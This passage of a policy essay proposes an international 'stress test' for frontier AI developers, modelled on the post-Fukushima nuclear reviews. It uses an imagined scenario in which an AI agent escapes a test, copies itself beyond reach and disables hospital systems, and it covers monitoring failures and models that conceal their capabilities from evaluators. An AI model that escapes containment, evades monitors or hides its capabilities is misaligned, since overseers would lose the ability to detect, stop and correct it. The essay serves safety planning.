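The four companies whose models broke into real systems in 2026 are all American, and most of the other leading developers are American or Chinese. Seventeen national regulators wrote reports for the nuclear stress tests. If each developer's home country wrote one for AI, only two or three reports might matter. With so few to compare, the reviewers would learn little about which authorities were strict.

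The United States and China would also be unlikely to admit each other's experts. According to Hatz's summary, a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The European Commission reported that Russia examined its nuclear plants in its own way after Fukushima, and China might prefer to do the same with its AI developers. This could still improve safety in China, but foreigners could not easily compare the results.

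One advantage of concentration in the AI industry is that it could make regulators easier to compare. In the stress tests, each reactor had a single national regulator, so when two countries reported different margins, the reviewers often could not tell whether the plants or the regulators differed. A company can sell the same AI model in dozens of countries, so several authorities could examine the same developer. If the AI Office found a serious weakness and the American centre did not, the difference would be a fair basis for comparing the two authorities only if both had seen the same records.

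### An imagined incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at one company and disables hospital computer systems in several countries for four days. Governments then decide to ask every developer of comparable models the same questions.

They would not have to wait for an agreed explanation of the escape. Like WENRA's, an AI specification could simply assume that one defence after another had failed:

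| Assumed failure | What the developer would have to report |
|---|---|
| The model attempts something harmful despite its training | What else would block it, and whether that depends on the model's cooperation |
| The barrier around the test fails | Which outside systems, passwords, money and computers the agent could reach |
| Automatic monitoring misses the escape | How long it would take a member of staff to notice |
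| The first attempt to stop the agent fails | How long it would take to stop every copy |
| Harm is already under way | Whom the company would warn, how soon, and which records would survive |

Several other rules in the Belgian nuclear specification would work well for AI. The least favourable operating state for an AI company might be a cybersecurity test with the usual filters switched off. Instead of a 72-hour wait for heavy equipment, developers could assume that no victim would alert them, because the victims Anthropic reached in 2026 had not noticed the break-ins.

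The AI equivalent of an accident at several reactors at once would be a flaw shared by thousands of copies of one model. For each answer they give the review, developers should say whether an outsider, only their own staff, or nobody has checked it.

The specification would also require a search for cliff edges, where a small change in conditions makes an accident much worse. Staff can stop a model by switching off the developer's computers as long as it runs only there, but not once an agent has copied it to a computer elsewhere. A few more minutes or one more password could therefore allow an agent to cause a much worse accident.

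Reviewers could easily compare some of the answers without first agreeing on why the models had misbehaved. For example, one of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, and the company took about seven months to notice it, finding it in August. The British institute stopped its own tests within an hour of noticing unusual data.

### Following the review through its three stages

AI developers could carry out the self-assessment faster than nuclear operators, and in one respect better. A developer can safely simulate an AI system's escape and measure how long its monitors and staff take to react, whereas a nuclear operator can't flood a reactor to find out which pump fails first. Developers can also search their records, as Anthropic did quickly but incompletely in July 2026.

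*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) offers a way to choose which incidents to rehearse. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of tracing how decisions by the people and machines controlling a system could lead to a loss. Companies could share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in response plans and exercises. The paper cites a warning from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that governments are underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years.

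A company might limit its self-assessment to the models it sells and argue that its internal ones are still research. That would defeat much of the assessment's purpose, because internal models can be more capable than public ones, and the main model in OpenAI's 2026 incident was an internal prototype.

For the national check, an authority would need to repeat some of the exercises, read a sample of the original records, and reject answers that were too vague. In Europe, the AI Office could demand the documents and appoint experts to help. In the United States, the federal centre could only request them, and the review would probably stall there if even one leading company refused. Governments could put some pressure on companies that refused by publishing their names, but a company facing lawsuits over hospital failures might prefer bad publicity to handing over evidence.

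The AI Office could try to check all the companies itself. This would be better than leaving out the American ones, but a company might withhold its newest model from Europe to avoid the examination. The AI Office would also need American cooperation to inspect offices or interview staff in California.

Experts from other countries could read the answers and choose which records to examine, much as the nuclear reviewers chose a plant to visit. There would be perhaps a dozen developers to review, so the experts would have far fewer sites to cover than the nuclear reviewers had in 2012.

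But the foreign reviewers would also need national reports to review. If no American authority had questioned the American companies, the reviewers would have to examine the companies directly. That could still uncover dangerous practices, but it would be an audit of developers and would not test a regulator's rigor.

### Secrecy and commercial confidentiality

A recent review of Anthropic shows what companies might offer reviewers and what they would withhold. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, with access to training data, test scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz quotes its description of this access as "unprecedented".

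According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

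Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but the safety concern is also reasonable, since publishing the information could help competitors build dangerous models sooner. However, removing it prevents readers from checking METR's conclusions against the evidence, which Greenpeace's consultants were able to do with the nuclear national reports.

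The imagined stress test would require access to fewer secrets than METR's study did. A company can disclose that it took seven months to notice a break-in without revealing how to train a better model. The design of its monitoring is more sensitive, because attackers could use a detailed description to avoid detection. Governments could therefore publish the detection times and the reviewers' judgments, and show the technical details only to reviewers with security clearance.

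The reviewers would need to examine those details company by company, unlike the nuclear security group, which discussed only general methods. An AI review that treated everything sensitive in the same way would miss most of the subject, because deliberate attacks and break-ins are among the main dangers. The review would also need a rule on who controls the text. The nuclear review teams made the final decisions on their country reports. A company should be able to ask for the removal of certain kinds of information, such as passwords and victims' names, but not of embarrassing findings.

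Governments would also have to trust one another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) discusses the opportunities and risks of those two institutes sharing information with the wider network. A government that gave nine others secrets about its leading companies would have to trust even the least careful of them to protect those secrets.

### Thirteen months

The nuclear stress tests took 13 months, from the leaders' order on 25 March 2011 to the endorsement of the results on 26 April 2012. The reactors changed little in that time, but AI models would change a great deal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for METR) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task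 if it succeeds half the time.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, thirteen months would contain about 3.6 doublings, or roughly a twelvefold increase. A model that could do one day's work when the review began might have a successor that could do twelve days' work when it ended. The table gives the same calculation for shorter periods and for a doubling time twice as long.

| Period | Nuclear equivalent | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7.2 months per doubling |
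|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 months | Operators' assessments | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 months | Date of the plant descriptions to endorsement | 6.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 13 months | Leaders' order to endorsement | 12 times | 3.5 times |

The slower rate is only an illustration, but there are reasons to consider one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, for real work that is messier than a test. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Even at half of METR's rate, models at the end of a 13-month review would be quite different from those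 it had examined.

Precautions that are adequate for one model may fail with the next, as the British institute found when it kept allowing internet access. However, a model that can work twelve times as long is not necessarily twelve times as dangerous or as hard to contain.

Developers could deal with this by reporting margins in terms of AI agents' ability, as nuclear operators reported them in metres of water. A company might state that its test environment had contained agents able to complete day-long hacking tasks, and that nobody had tested it with stronger ones. Once the company built a more capable model, that statement would clearly be out of date. This approach would require a reliable scale of ability, and the full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

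### A shorter review, or one of practices

Governments could finish an AI review in three months, much less time than the stress tests took, if they agreed on the questions in advance and gave developers, authorities and foreign reviewers a month each. This assumes that companies have to answer and that authorities already have staff. ENSREG called time the main constraint on the stress tests, even with their longer schedule.

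Hurried answers would contain mistakes, as Anthropic's first report on the 2026 incidents did. A three-month review should therefore focus on how long it takes to notice and stop an escape, and leave why a model misbehaved to a slower investigation.

Another possibility is to review developers' practices instead of their models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and it cites an account of how nuclear operators review one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. Reviewers could ask who watches the monitors at night, who may stop a test, and whether the company has ever practised warning the victims of an incident. The answers would probably stay valid longer than the results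 of testing one model.

A review of practices would also depend less on a model behaving normally during a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that compulsory evaluations are not enough if a model can conceal its capabilities. But a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. Reviewers would learn more by combining interviews with the simulated escapes, because a procedure that looks sound on paper may take days to work.

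Governments could also collect much of this information before an accident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned training runs for their most advanced models and, at a later stage of regulation, have to submit a risk assessment before each run. The assessment might include a structured argument that the run would be acceptably safe, like the safety cases for nuclear plants. The authority would then know which unreleased models existed and what their developers had promised about them. After an accident, it could ask companies to correct and extend these documents, as nuclear operators in 2011 started from the analyses in their licensing files.
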